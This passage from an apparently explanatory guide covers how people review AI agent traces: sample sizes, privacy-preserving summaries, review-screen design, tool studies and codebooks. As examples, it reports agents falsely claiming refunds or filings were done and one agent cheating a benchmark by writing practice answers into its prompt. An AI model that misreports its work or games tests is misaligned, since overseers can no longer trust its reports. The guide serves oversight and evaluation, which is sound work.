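When the aim is discovery, practitioners stop reading when they no longer learn anything new. hamel.dev recommends reading at least 100 varied traces, and more for as long as they reveal new kinds of failure or change the definitions of known ones. Langfuse's rule of thumb is to stop after 20 traces in a row without a new category. That is a short run, because even if the 20 are random, undiscovered kinds of failure could still affect up to 14% of sessions.

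*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a small sample leaves out. The study used language models to sort 3,211 failed discussions among groups of AI agents into categories, then checked how many of these categories smaller samples would reveal. Fifty failed discussions were enough to find all the broad categories and 81% of the fine ones. Two hundred revealed 92% of the fine categories, and 2,000 revealed 99%. These samples contained only failures, however, and to collect 50 failures the refund shop would have to read about 260 random sessions or 83 flagged ones.

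An agent also develops new faults as it changes. hamel.dev suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 a week in between, and always after an incident. A team estimating the failure rate should set the number of sessions before it starts reviewing, because reviewers who stop when the rate looks good will tend to report one that is too low.

### When staff may not read the sessions

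Contracts or privacy rules may forbid staff to open users' sessions. In that case, hamel.dev recommends first looking for real sessions that the team may read, from customers who agree to share them or from test users. The next options are review by experts who already have access and removal of sensitive details, and synthetic sessions are a last resort. Each option has drawbacks. For example, users who consent may differ from the rest, and redaction tools miss some sensitive details.

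A model can also read the sessions and show people only summaries of large groups of sessions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 through a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, without seeing any of the conversations themselves. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the procedure.

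1. The researchers write questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user.
2. Claude answers every question for each conversation in the sample.
3. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups free-text answers by similarity.
4. Claude writes a short description of each group.
5. The software drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic's staff check the remaining descriptions before sharing them.

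Such summaries can reveal broad patterns. The Stanford researchers found that friction between people and Claude was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted.

Specialists at Imperial College London tested the protection by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They could not, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that without formal privacy guarantees, this audit does not prove that users are protected.

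The same protection makes the summaries hard to check. The researchers first tried their questions on a public collection of conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld all results from one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

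Anthropic also advises against using the free-text groups to measure how common a problem is. If Claude is asked to name a fault in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The descriptions tend to be uncharitable, so a correct answer without hedging may be described as "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group even if it covers several topics. To measure how common a problem is, Anthropic recommends questions with fixed categories, including an option for "nothing notable".

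The refund shop could therefore ask a model whether the agent in each session refunded the item the customer had named, with the options "yes", "no", "no refund" and "can't tell". It should not ask the model what the agent did wrong. Someone with permission to read sessions would still have to check a random sample of the answers.

Minimum group sizes can hide rare failures. If the shop's minimum were 200 sessions, its 160 wrong refunds a week would disappear or merge into a larger group. Anthropic plans to raise its own minimums substantially, which will improve privacy but hide more small groups. Even if the wrong refunds formed their own group, the summary would not show which customers the shop owes money.

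## Showing a long run so that a reviewer can judge it

The headphones refund has five steps, and a reviewer can read the whole trace on one screen. Many runs are far longer. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems, notes in *Analyzing long agent transcripts* that one transcript can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A transcript of 200,000 tokens would take about ten hours to read if it were all English prose. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed an earlier release of SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions, in which the average session has about 460 recorded entries, including 61 tool calls.

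The order of the log also makes review harder. Suppose a wedding planner asks the invented refund shop to take back 30 items from six orders. The agent makes 140 tool calls. It looks up all the orders, then reads the policy for each kind of item, then issues the refunds. To judge whether item 17 got the right refund, a reviewer needs its price from step 9, the policy from step 61 and the refund from step 118. Someone reading from top to bottom would have to remember 30 prices for a hundred steps. At the shop's usual five minutes per session, they would have about two seconds per call.

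### Laying out the trace

Much of the advice on review screens comes from people who have built them. In *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar list features they have seen work well, but give no measurements. They advise keeping the screen minimal because every feature needs maintenance.

The first recommendation is to display the agent's output in the form natural to the work, so that an email looks like an email and code has coloured syntax. For the refund agent, the reviewer should see each message as it appeared on the customer's phone. A reviewer who reads raw text may miss that a list of refunds ran off the edge of the screen, or may mark down a table that was clear in the app.

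A review screen that copies the customer's view too closely can hide the agent's mistakes. Abedraba (2025), in *Vibe Coding a Custom Annotation UI*, describes a screen that shows only the user's messages on one side, the assistant's replies on the other, and timestamps where they matter. He argues that subject experts shouldn't have to learn how traces work. But on that screen the headphones refund looks correct, because the wrong order number appears only in the tool call. The shop can show reviewers the action without the technical format by having a program turn each refund call into a line such as "Refunded order 5180, phone case, $24". The program should take those details from the call and the order database, not from the agent's message, because that message is what the reviewers are checking.

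Less important details in a long run should also be collapsed, with the full trace still available, as hamel.dev recommends. Salesforce's *AgentLens* (2026), an inspector for the company's agent platform, has filters that hide variable updates, reasoning steps and lists of available tools. For the refund agent, a reasonable rule is to collapse successful lookups and show every refund, cancellation, message to the customer and error. In the wedding planner's session, this would leave the 30 refunds and a handful of other entries visible. A wrong lookup can still cause a wrong refund, so each refund needs a link to the lookups behind it, and each collapsed group needs a label such as "12 order lookups, 1 failed".

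Colour can help a reviewer find errors but can't show which ones matter. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, built VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a flow of steps and marks failed steps in red. One of their users saw three red steps in a research task. The first came from a search tool's rate limit, and later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent had no tool for writing files, and it never produced the web page the user had asked for. VibeTrace would mark no step red in the headphones session, because the refund tool returned "success".

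The request and the final answer should stay in view while the reviewer scrolls through the steps, because the reviewer is comparing the steps with both. Users may also change the request during the run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company gave tasks to a web-browsing agent, and several revised their goals after seeing partial results, for example by adding dishes to a pizza order. If only the opening message stayed in view, a correct response to the later request would look like a mistake, so the screen should list every instruction with the step at which it arrived.

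When an agent hands part of a task to a helper agent, the helper's steps should appear underneath the step that started them. VibeTrace gives each subtask or helper its own card, with its running time and cost, and Salesforce has the inspector jump to the next agent at each handover. The folded card should show what the main agent asked for and what the helper reported back. Suppose the refund agent asks a helper to file four claims with a courier and the helper replies "all four filed". If the steps inside the card contain only three filings, the reviewer can see that the false report began with the helper and that the main agent only passed it on.

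Reviewers should see an agent's account of its work next to the actual result. In the pizza task, one participant believed a log entry in which the agent reported adding three items to the cart, but the browser showed two. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a tool that saves a coding agent's files after every tool call and displays what changed. With it, users could see that one call had returned a success message without changing any code. For the headphones session, the comparison would look like this.

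| Order | Agent's closing message | Database after the session |
|---|---|---|
| 5108, headphones, $60 | Refund has gone through | No refund |
| 5180, phone case, $24 | Not mentioned | $24 refunded |

The shop has to save the database entries when the session ends. If a colleague corrects the refund on Tuesday and the reviewer opens the trace on Wednesday, the live database will make the agent look right.

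Keyboard shortcuts are easy to add, and both hamel.dev and Abedraba recommend them. If they saved ten seconds a session, the refund shop's reviewers would save about half an hour of the 17 hours they spend on 200 sessions, a small but welcome gain. To show progress, hamel.dev also suggests a counter such as "Trace 45 of 100". Abedraba has the page move to the next trace as soon as the reviewer submits a score. Automatic advance needs an undo key, because a reviewer who presses the wrong number has already left the page.

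Redaction should remove personal details without hiding the fault from the reviewer. Lookups often return more than the customer typed, such as an address or part of a card number, so the software has to redact tool results as well as messages. It should give each order its own label, such as "order A" and "order B", and use that label in every message, call and database entry. If it replaced every order number with "[number]", the reviewer couldn't tell order 5108 from order 5180 and wouldn't see the fault. Amounts and dates should stay, because the reviewer needs them to apply the policy. The shop should redact the trace before loading it into the review tool, so that folded sections and search results don't contain the originals.

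A team doesn't have to build all this at once. Abedraba made his screen in an afternoon with AI coding tools, on top of a system that already stored the traces and scores. He thinks a custom screen is worth building when non-technical people review regularly, when the material needs to be displayed in a special way, or when speed matters. A sole reviewer who can read the traces in a standard tool should keep using it.

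### Atlas: arranging a run by goal, decision and product

Folding and nesting shorten a log but leave it in time order. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, tried arranging long research runs around the questions people ask when they come back to them. They first interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents tasks lasting from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One found by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. A single wrong "if" statement invalidated another's entire experiment, and they caught it only because an expert could tell the result was suspicious. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, then found a mistake in how it carried the plan out.

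From these interviews, they distinguished three levels at which people try to understand a run.

| Level | What the reviewer wants to know | Example from the headphones session |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What was the run for, and did the work serve it? | The customer wants $60 back for the headphones |
| Decision | What did the agent choose, what did it set aside, and why? | It picked order 5180 over order 5108 |
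| Artifact | What did it produce, and how do the pieces fit together? | A $24 refund and a closing message |

The Atlas screen shows the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show directions it pursued, put off or ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card showing what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was meant to serve the goal. The reviewer can arrange the products, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments, as a list, timeline, table, graph, scatter plot or set of clusters. Links run in both directions, so a reviewer who doubts a finding can go to the step that produced it and from there back to the goal.

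To test Atlas, Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers for two questions each from their own work and had an agent investigate every question. The runs took 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items. Each researcher spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and 20 minutes reviewing the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer. Half used Atlas first. Both gave access to the complete transcript and all the files, and the transcript in the ordinary workspace also mentioned the directions the agent had put off or ruled out. The main difference was therefore how they arranged the information.

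| Median self-report | Ordinary workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of what it produced (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided. They could tell which files existed on either screen, but found it harder to see how the files were related on the ordinary screen. Three preferred the ordinary screen for keeping their place, and two of them attributed this to still learning Atlas. Some participants found the two screens about equally useful for deciding whether findings contradicted one another or answered the research question.

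These are self-reports from people who knew which screen they were using. Suh and colleagues state that their study does not establish whether Atlas makes checking more accurate. The nearest evidence is one incident from a later trial, in which six of the participants used Atlas for about a week. One of them thought from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

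The tree also depends partly on the agent's account. Under the instructions in the paper's appendix, the agent must record which options it postponed or ruled out, and at one stage must list two or three postponed options unless only one path was truly plausible. The runs in the study averaged 22 postponed options over 16 turns, and some of those options may exist only because the instructions required them. A reviewer can use the branches to find a decision, but should treat the reason written on a branch as a claim to check.

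### Speed, accuracy and confidence

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that splits a trace into an activity feed, a timeline, a file list and a record of terminal commands. Eight people tested it on runs in which an agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt. Each person saw one run in AgentGUI and a different one in the agent's standard dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard.

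With only eight people, the researchers could check every pattern of results that chance might have produced. They subtracted each person's dashboard time from their AgentGUI time. If the choice of screen made no difference, each of the eight differences was equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁸, or 256, equally likely patterns. Only six of these have an average difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction, so the p-value is 6/256, or 0.023. The p-value for accuracy is 8/256, or 0.031. The lowest possible p-value with eight people is 2/256, which requires all eight to differ in the same direction, as they did on questions about how the agent had spent its time.

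Eight people are therefore enough to show that the time saving was probably not luck, but too few to measure its size well. They were also fairly similar to one another and saw only four runs between them. The accuracy result is weaker, because one person scored 50% on the dashboard while the other seven averaged about 84%.

The questions also asked people to look up facts and told them where to look. In one of the four runs, the agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into the prompt. It then scored 100% in practice and 42% on the real test. Finding facts quickly is a different skill from noticing this without being told to look for it and recognising it as cheating.

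Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace with 20 people, who each answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with VibeTrace and five with the coding agent's own log. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took less than half as long with VibeTrace. Some questions were about where an error was or what had caused it, which is closer to what a reviewer does. But anyone asked where the error is can infer that there is one, a hint that a reviewer doesn't get.

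The study in *AgentStepper* gave 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates a harder job. Half used the tool and half used log files. The two groups did about equally well on questions about what an agent had done, with median scores of 67% and 64%. They then had 12 minutes each to find two bugs in the programs that ran the agents. Tool users succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and log users in 2 of 12. This result is promising but very uncertain. The paper calls the difference on each bug statistically significant, but tool users had three of the four successes on each bug, and they would do at least that well about one time in five if the tool made no difference.

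The test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closest to real review, because people had to decide whether an agent's answer was right. The researchers first tried three summaries with 12 people: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People correctly handled 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who approved a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable.

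The researchers then built a screen that links each requirement and assumption in the checklist to highlighted passages and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this screen and four with the agent's ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two verdicts out of 48.

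Those two verdicts came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The study's published averages fit together only if people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers on each screen. They also rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new screen. The new screen made people faster when they caught an error (230 seconds, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace), but it also made them more confident when they approved a wrong answer (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

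| Study | What people had to do | Ordinary view | New view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 8 people | Look up facts about a run | 80% right, 145 s | 93% right, 90 s |
| Yan and colleagues, 20 people | Answer multiple-choice questions on a run and its errors | 76% right, 100 s | 95% right, 44 s |
| *AgentStepper*, 12 people | Find a bug in the agent's program | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
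| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people | Decide whether the agent's answer was right | 73% right, 233 s | 77% right, 221 s |

The gains are large where people looked up facts and almost absent where they had to judge an answer. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the kind of task explains this, but a team should be careful about expecting the larger savings in its own reviews. If the refund shop's reviewers saved 38% of their time, as in the AgentGUI study, their 17 hours a week would fall to about 10. At the 5% saving in the last row, they would need about 16.

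Many tools have even less evidence behind them. *TraceView* (2026) asked five researchers whether its display of program-repair runs was clear and useful, but did not test whether they understood the runs correctly. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) asked five people to search sets of 25 runs for patterns, such as a command repeated at least 20 times, using its viewer and another viewer. The paper acknowledges that everyone used the two viewers in the same order and that the tasks may have favoured a visual tool.

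The refund shop could run a better test on its own sessions. Suppose its reviewers catch 55% of faulty sessions on the old screen, and the shop hopes the new one will raise that to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 90 verdicts on faulty sessions for each screen, nearly four times as many as in the study of the checklist. It should use sessions whose faults it already knows, because at an error rate of 15%, about 600 random sessions would contain only 90 faulty ones. It should also mix in correct sessions, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

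### Letting a model read first

A team can also use a language model to read the traces and show reviewers where to look. Transluce's tool Docent summarises, groups and searches transcripts, and answers questions about them. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, an investigation has two kinds of step. A query step selects traces by recorded facts, such as the model version or the score, without using a language model. A reading step gives the selected traces to a language model with an instruction. The manual's main example follows.

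1. A query picks 100 transcripts.
2. A model reads each transcript separately and writes one or two sentences on any mistakes the agent made.
3. A second query collects the 100 summaries.
4. A model reads all the summaries together and sorts the mistakes into five to ten categories.

A person can inspect each reading step and approve it before it runs. This matters because coding agents that analyse data may parse it wrongly, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story, and none of this is visible in the finished report (Transluce, *Introducing Analysis Plans*, 2026).

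The wording of the instruction matters as much as the software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent on 2,184 transcripts from agent benchmarks. It started with simple questions, such as whether the agent had followed instructions or gamed the test, and refined them repeatedly, usually until each had become a full decision tree. NIST, the US standards institute, also recommends designing and validating such automatic readers in a loop. The refund shop would need to refine and test its own question about whether the agent refunded the item the customer had named, since a model might answer yes when the agent refunded the right amount on the wrong order.

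*Transect* (2026) describes a tool that uses labels instead of prose. A model labels the agent's activity, and the tool places the labels on a turn-by-turn timeline with recorded events and token use. Reviewers can follow each label to the original transcript. A label such as "checking policy" is easier to verify than a paragraph, but it can be wrong in the same way.

A summary can repeat an agent's false account and make it more convincing. A model asked to summarise the headphones session might easily copy the agent's closing message and write "The agent confirmed eligibility and refunded the headphones". The reviewer would then see that the customer's thanks, the agent's message and the summary agree, although all three come from the same mistaken statement.

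The checklist in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues repeated the agent's mistakes by design. The researchers wrote its entries by hand but followed the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. They suggest these ticks may have contributed to people's misplaced confidence. The 12 developers Yan and colleagues interviewed already distrusted summaries written by agents and preferred a record of what the agent had done.

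Linking each claim in a summary to its source lets a reviewer check the claim without reading the whole trace. If the summary falsely says the agent "refunded the headphones," a reviewer can catch the error from a link to step 4, which shows a refund call for order 5180 and $24. A link to step 5 would show only the agent's own message, which appears to support the claim. Claims about actions should link to the tool call and the resulting database entry, because a message is good evidence only of what the agent told the customer.

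A chain of summaries makes checking slower. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, each step of an analysis can cite only the material passed directly into it. In the example with 100 transcripts, the model that creates the categories receives only the summaries. A reviewer who doubts a category has to open the summaries cited for it, then the transcript behind each one.

Links also can't show what a summary leaves out. If the agent cancelled a second order by mistake and the summary doesn't mention it, the reviewer has no link to click. A program can help by listing every call in the log that changed something. For the refund agent, it would list refunds and cancellations next to the closing message, so that a reviewer could spot any the message left out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* uses a similar separation at scale, extracting the agent's actions and its narration as separate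 sequences so that a program can look for omissions.

### A review screen for the refund agent

The following specification puts these choices together for the invented shop.

| Part of the screen | What it shows | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top strip | Every request the customer made, the agent's final message, and the refund policy in force that day | Stays in view while the rest scrolls |
| Conversation | The messages as the customer's phone displayed them | Selecting a message highlights the steps that led to it |
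| Steps | Refunds, cancellations, messages, handovers and errors | Lookups fold into a counted line; a helper's steps sit under the step that started them |
| Item table | For each item: what the customer asked for, price, days since delivery, order number in the refund call, and amount refunded | A program fills it from the log and the database as saved at the end of the session, and adds no ticks or colours |
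| Summary | A few sentences by a model, closed at first | Each claim about an action links to a tool call and its database entry |
| Form | The reviewer's questions and a space for notes | Number keys answer, arrow keys move between sessions, one key undoes; a counter shows "45 of 200" |

The software redacts the trace before it reaches any of these parts, replacing names and order numbers with consistent labels. The customer's rating, the dissatisfaction detector's flag and any automatic grade stay hidden until the reviewer has saved a verdict, because a reviewer who sees "pass" first may look less carefully. hamel.dev suggests displaying automatic verdicts beside the trace, which is convenient for diagnosing a known fault.

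In the headphones session, the item table has two rows. The headphones row shows a refund request, a $60 price, nine days since delivery and no refund. The phone case row shows a $24 refund and no request for one. The reviewer doesn't need to open a tool call to see that the agent refunded the wrong item, and can follow the link to step 4 to confirm that it sent the wrong order number.

For the wedding planner, the same table has 30 rows, each showing a price, a delivery date and a refund that are up to a hundred steps apart in the log. The reviewer can check the amounts by reading across the rows, and open the steps only where a row looks wrong or depends on something the table can't hold, such as whether a photograph showed a torn dress. Even with the table, checking 30 items takes more than five minutes, so the shop should allow more time for such sessions. If it skipped them, its failure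 rate would cover only short sessions.

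## Asking reviewers questions and checking their answers

The refund shop still needs to write the questions for the form on its review screen. hamel.dev recommends starting with an empty box for notes and writing the questions after people have read some sessions. It advises against starting with a detailed list, because reviewers who concentrate on checking each item tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. The shop would risk this if it wrote its questions in advance from the refund policy and guesses about what might go wrong.

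### From free notes to a codebook

In the first stage, which qualitative researchers call open coding, a reviewer reads a session, marks it pass or fail, and writes down in plain words anything that made it worse for the user. This includes faults outside the model, such as a missing tracking link that the agent cannot fetch. hamel.dev suggests reviewing at least the first 30 sessions without help from a model, since its early guesses can bias the reviewer.

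The team then sorts the notes into types of failure, a step called axial coding. In Langfuse's example of the phone-help chatbot for a parent, some notes were as short as "Too long". A language model sorted the notes and grouped two faults together: the chatbot failing to mention that it was not the parent's real child, and the chatbot actively playing the child, including showing emotional attachment. A person separated them because the first fault needed an extra instruction and the second needed a weaker one. The final list had eight types, each with a one-sentence definition.

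Langfuse says to split types by root cause, but it also tells reviewers to describe behaviour in their notes and leave out the diagnosis. A team can do both by first grouping by what the traces show, then splitting a group once the causes are known. The refund shop might start with one type for refunds on the wrong item. If it then finds that some come from swapped digits and others from a search that returned the wrong order, it can split the type in two.

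The codebook records the types with their definitions and examples. Part of one for the invented shop might look like this.

| Label | Definition | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | The agent refunds an item the customer did not ask about | Refunds the phone case when the headphones crackle | The customer typed the wrong order number |
| False completion | The agent reports an action that the database does not show | "Your refund has gone through", with no refund | The refund exists but the bank is slow |
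| Rule broken | The agent's action violates the policy in force that day | Full refund on day 45 | A correct refusal that annoyed the customer |
| Repeated question | The agent asks for a fact the customer has already given | Asks twice for the order number | Asks the customer to confirm before refunding |

The headphones session gets the first two labels. The last column matters most, because reviewers need more help with borderline cases than with clear ones.

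Before anyone labels hundreds of sessions, two reviewers should independently label the same 30 or so. For each disagreement, hamel.dev suggests asking which part of the codebook caused it and what rule would settle similar cases. Suppose the agent writes "your refund has gone through" a minute before it calls the refund tool. One reviewer marks a false completion and the other doesn't, because the refund did arrive. The team then adds a sentence about timing to the codebook, relabels the affected sessions and tries the new wording on fresh ones.

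A dispute does not always require a new label. The instructions for revising criteria in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) are to first clarify the boundaries between existing labels, add a label only when a recurring problem fits none of them, and merge only true duplicates.

### Why criteria change, and what to relabel

Even a careful codebook will change as people use it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners grade a language model's output. The model had to extract up to three well-known names from a tweet. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more output they wanted to require it only of most names. Another began to wonder whether "Nike"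 was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike". One participant twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad.

The study was small and each session lasted about an hour, but the problem it describes is hard to avoid because people need criteria to grade and have to grade to find out what their criteria are. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) later found the same pattern when people refined criteria for an automatic grader. They commonly made the criteria more specific, though some made them broader.

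Changing criteria is not always an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people are discovering what they wanted or fitting their criteria to the outputs they saw. The two practitioners who went from "every" to "most" may have been fitting theirs to the outputs, since they relaxed the standard after seeing that the model didn't meet it. Reviewers at the refund shop could likewise get used to curt replies and stop marking them. One check is to ask, before changing a definition, whether the shop would have let a human employee work to the new one.

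Drift in reviewers' standards can also look like improvement in the agent. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas from an AI system in two waves, and between the waves the researchers tuned the system to each person's first ratings. Higher ratings in the second wave could mean better ideas or changed standards, so the researchers corrected for drift before comparing the waves. The shop can do something similar by mixing 100 old sessions, unmarked, into a new batch. Suppose 80 of them passed in spring and 87 pass now. If 88% of the new version's sessions pass, most of the apparent eight-point gain comes from more lenient reviewers.

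When a definition changes, hamel.dev recommends relabelling the affected examples. Which ones those are depends on the change.

| Change to the codebook | Sessions to read again |
|---|---|
| Rename a label or merge two | None, since software can convert the old labels |
| Narrow a definition | Those that have the label |
| Split a label in two | Those that have the label |
| Widen a definition | Those that lack the label |
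| Add a label | All of them, including those that passed |

The time needed to relabel old sessions depends on whether the definition narrows or widens. If the shop has 1,000 labelled sessions and 60 have "false completion", narrowing that label means rereading the 60, which takes five hours. Widening it means rereading the other 940, which takes 78 hours. A team without that much time can relabel a random sample of the 940, or start counting under the new definition from the day it took effect. In either case it should store the codebook's version with each label, so that nobody later plots labels made under different definitions as a single trend.

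### Forms of question

hamel.dev prefers pass or fail to a scale from 1 to 5. Reviewers disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and they use the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions. It also argues that scales need larger samples to detect a difference, but that is true only if reviewers use the points inconsistently. If they used a fine scale consistently and the scores followed a bell curve, reducing each score to "above" or "below" the middle would mean reading over 50% more sessions to detect the same small change. The case for pass or fail therefore rests on how people use scales, which a trial round can test.

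Several yes-or-no questions can replace a scale and still keep some of its detail. The refund shop can ask reviewers whether the agent chose the right item, refunded the right amount, followed the policy and reported truthfully what it had done. A session that meets three of the four requirements is better than one that meets one, and the answers show what went wrong.

Reviewers also need a way to mark cases they can't decide. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) suggests "in-between" labels used only to collect difficult cases for separate work. A "can't tell" button does this for traces, provided that reviewers have to write what information was missing. Otherwise they will use it as the middle rating on a three-point scale.

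In a side-by-side question, the reviewer sees two attempts at the same request and picks the better one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had people rate four reviews of the same program together, because ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate items. The method suits qualities that are hard to define, such as tact in a refusal. But it doubles the reading, and the better attempt may still be wrong, for example because it refunded the wrong order. A team that uses this method should also ask reviewers whether each attempt was acceptable.

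The remaining choice is whether to judge the whole session or its steps. Potato's *Coding Agent Trace Annotation* describes two ways to label every step right or wrong. Reviewers can judge each step separately, or mark the first wrong step and let the software label the rest. With the second method, the reviewer of the headphones session would click step 4, the refund call. This method is much quicker on a run of 140 steps, and hamel.dev recommends concentrating on the first wrong step because early errors tend to cause later ones.

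The shortcut works badly when an agent makes a mistake and then recovers. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for labelling agents' steps, gives the example of a coordinating agent that sent sub-questions to two workers to find a person's name.

| Step | Right? |
|---|---|
| Coordinator asks for notable American character actors | No |
| Worker answers "Charlie Chaplin" after four rounds of searching | No |
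| Coordinator asks the same question again | No |
| Worker answers "Marlon Brando" after four more rounds | No |
| Coordinator asks who owns the radio station KWPW | Yes |
| Other worker answers "Bill McCutcheon" after two rounds | Yes |
| Coordinator asks whether McCutcheon is an actor | Yes |
| Worker reasons that he is a software engineer, then answers "yes" | No |
| Final answer: Bill McCutcheon | Yes |

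A reviewer asked only about the final answer would record a success, but the steps show eight wasted rounds of searching and a check whose reasoning contradicts its result. If the software treated everything after the first error as wrong, it would reject all nine steps, including the four that led to the right answer. Judging each step separately keeps those four and distinguishes the wasteful searches from the contradictory check, which is more worrying because it could approve a wrong name next time.

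Recording only the first error also distorts error counts. If the refund agent asks twice for an order number and then refunds the wrong item, reviewers record the repeated question but not the wrong refund. First errors are enough to discover how an agent fails, but a team that wants a rate for each type of error has to ask reviewers about each type in every session.

Annotrace can limit a question to certain kinds of step and can make it depend on an earlier answer. For example, it can ask what went wrong only if the reviewer rated a step's severity as critical. This saves time but makes "no problem" the quicker answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on 2,784 people, who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. That half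 accepted more of the wrong figures than the other half did, but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy wasn't lower.

For a shop looking for wrong refunds, the extra missed errors are the greater concern. The shop could require similar effort after a "pass", for instance by having the reviewer click the database entry that matches the customer's request. Beck and colleagues didn't test this, but it would at least remove the incentive to choose "pass" to avoid extra work.

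### Measuring agreement

To see whether different people would give the same answers, the shop has two reviewers judge the same 200 sessions without conferring.

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 150 | 18 | 168 |
| First reviewer fails | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The two reviewers agree on 170 sessions, or 85%. A reviewer who passed every session without reading it would agree with the first reviewer almost as often, 84% of the time.

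Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance if each kept the same pass rate but chose which sessions to pass at random. Here the first reviewer passes 84% of sessions and the second passes 81%. By chance, both would pass 68% of sessions (0.84 × 0.81) and both would fail 3% (0.16 × 0.19), so chance agreement is 71%.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

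The reviewers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With 200 sessions, the margin of error is about ±0.17. Kappa would be 0 for the reviewer who passes everything.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of faulty sessions, wrongly fail 5% of good ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Sessions with a fault | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
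|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 51% | 0.58 |
| 15% | 87% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 5% | 89% | 84% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 90% | 89% | 0.10 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. When faults are rare, most of the sessions they mark "fail" are false alarms, and two people seldom raise the same false alarm. The low kappa in the last row indicates that a single "fail" is weak evidence of a fault, but it doesn't show that the codebook is vague or the reviewers careless. So the shop shouldn't compare the kappa for a common label with that for a rare one, or conclude that reviewers have got worse because kappa fell after the agent improved. To test the definition of a rare label, it should assemble a set in which perhaps a third of the sessions have the fault.

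A simpler figure to report alongside kappa is how often the reviewers agree about failures. Of the shop's 200 sessions, at least one reviewer failed 50, and both failed 20 of those. So when one reviewer failed a session, the other agreed only 40% to 60% of the time, depending on how agreement is counted. This matters to anyone planning to act on a single reviewer's "fail".

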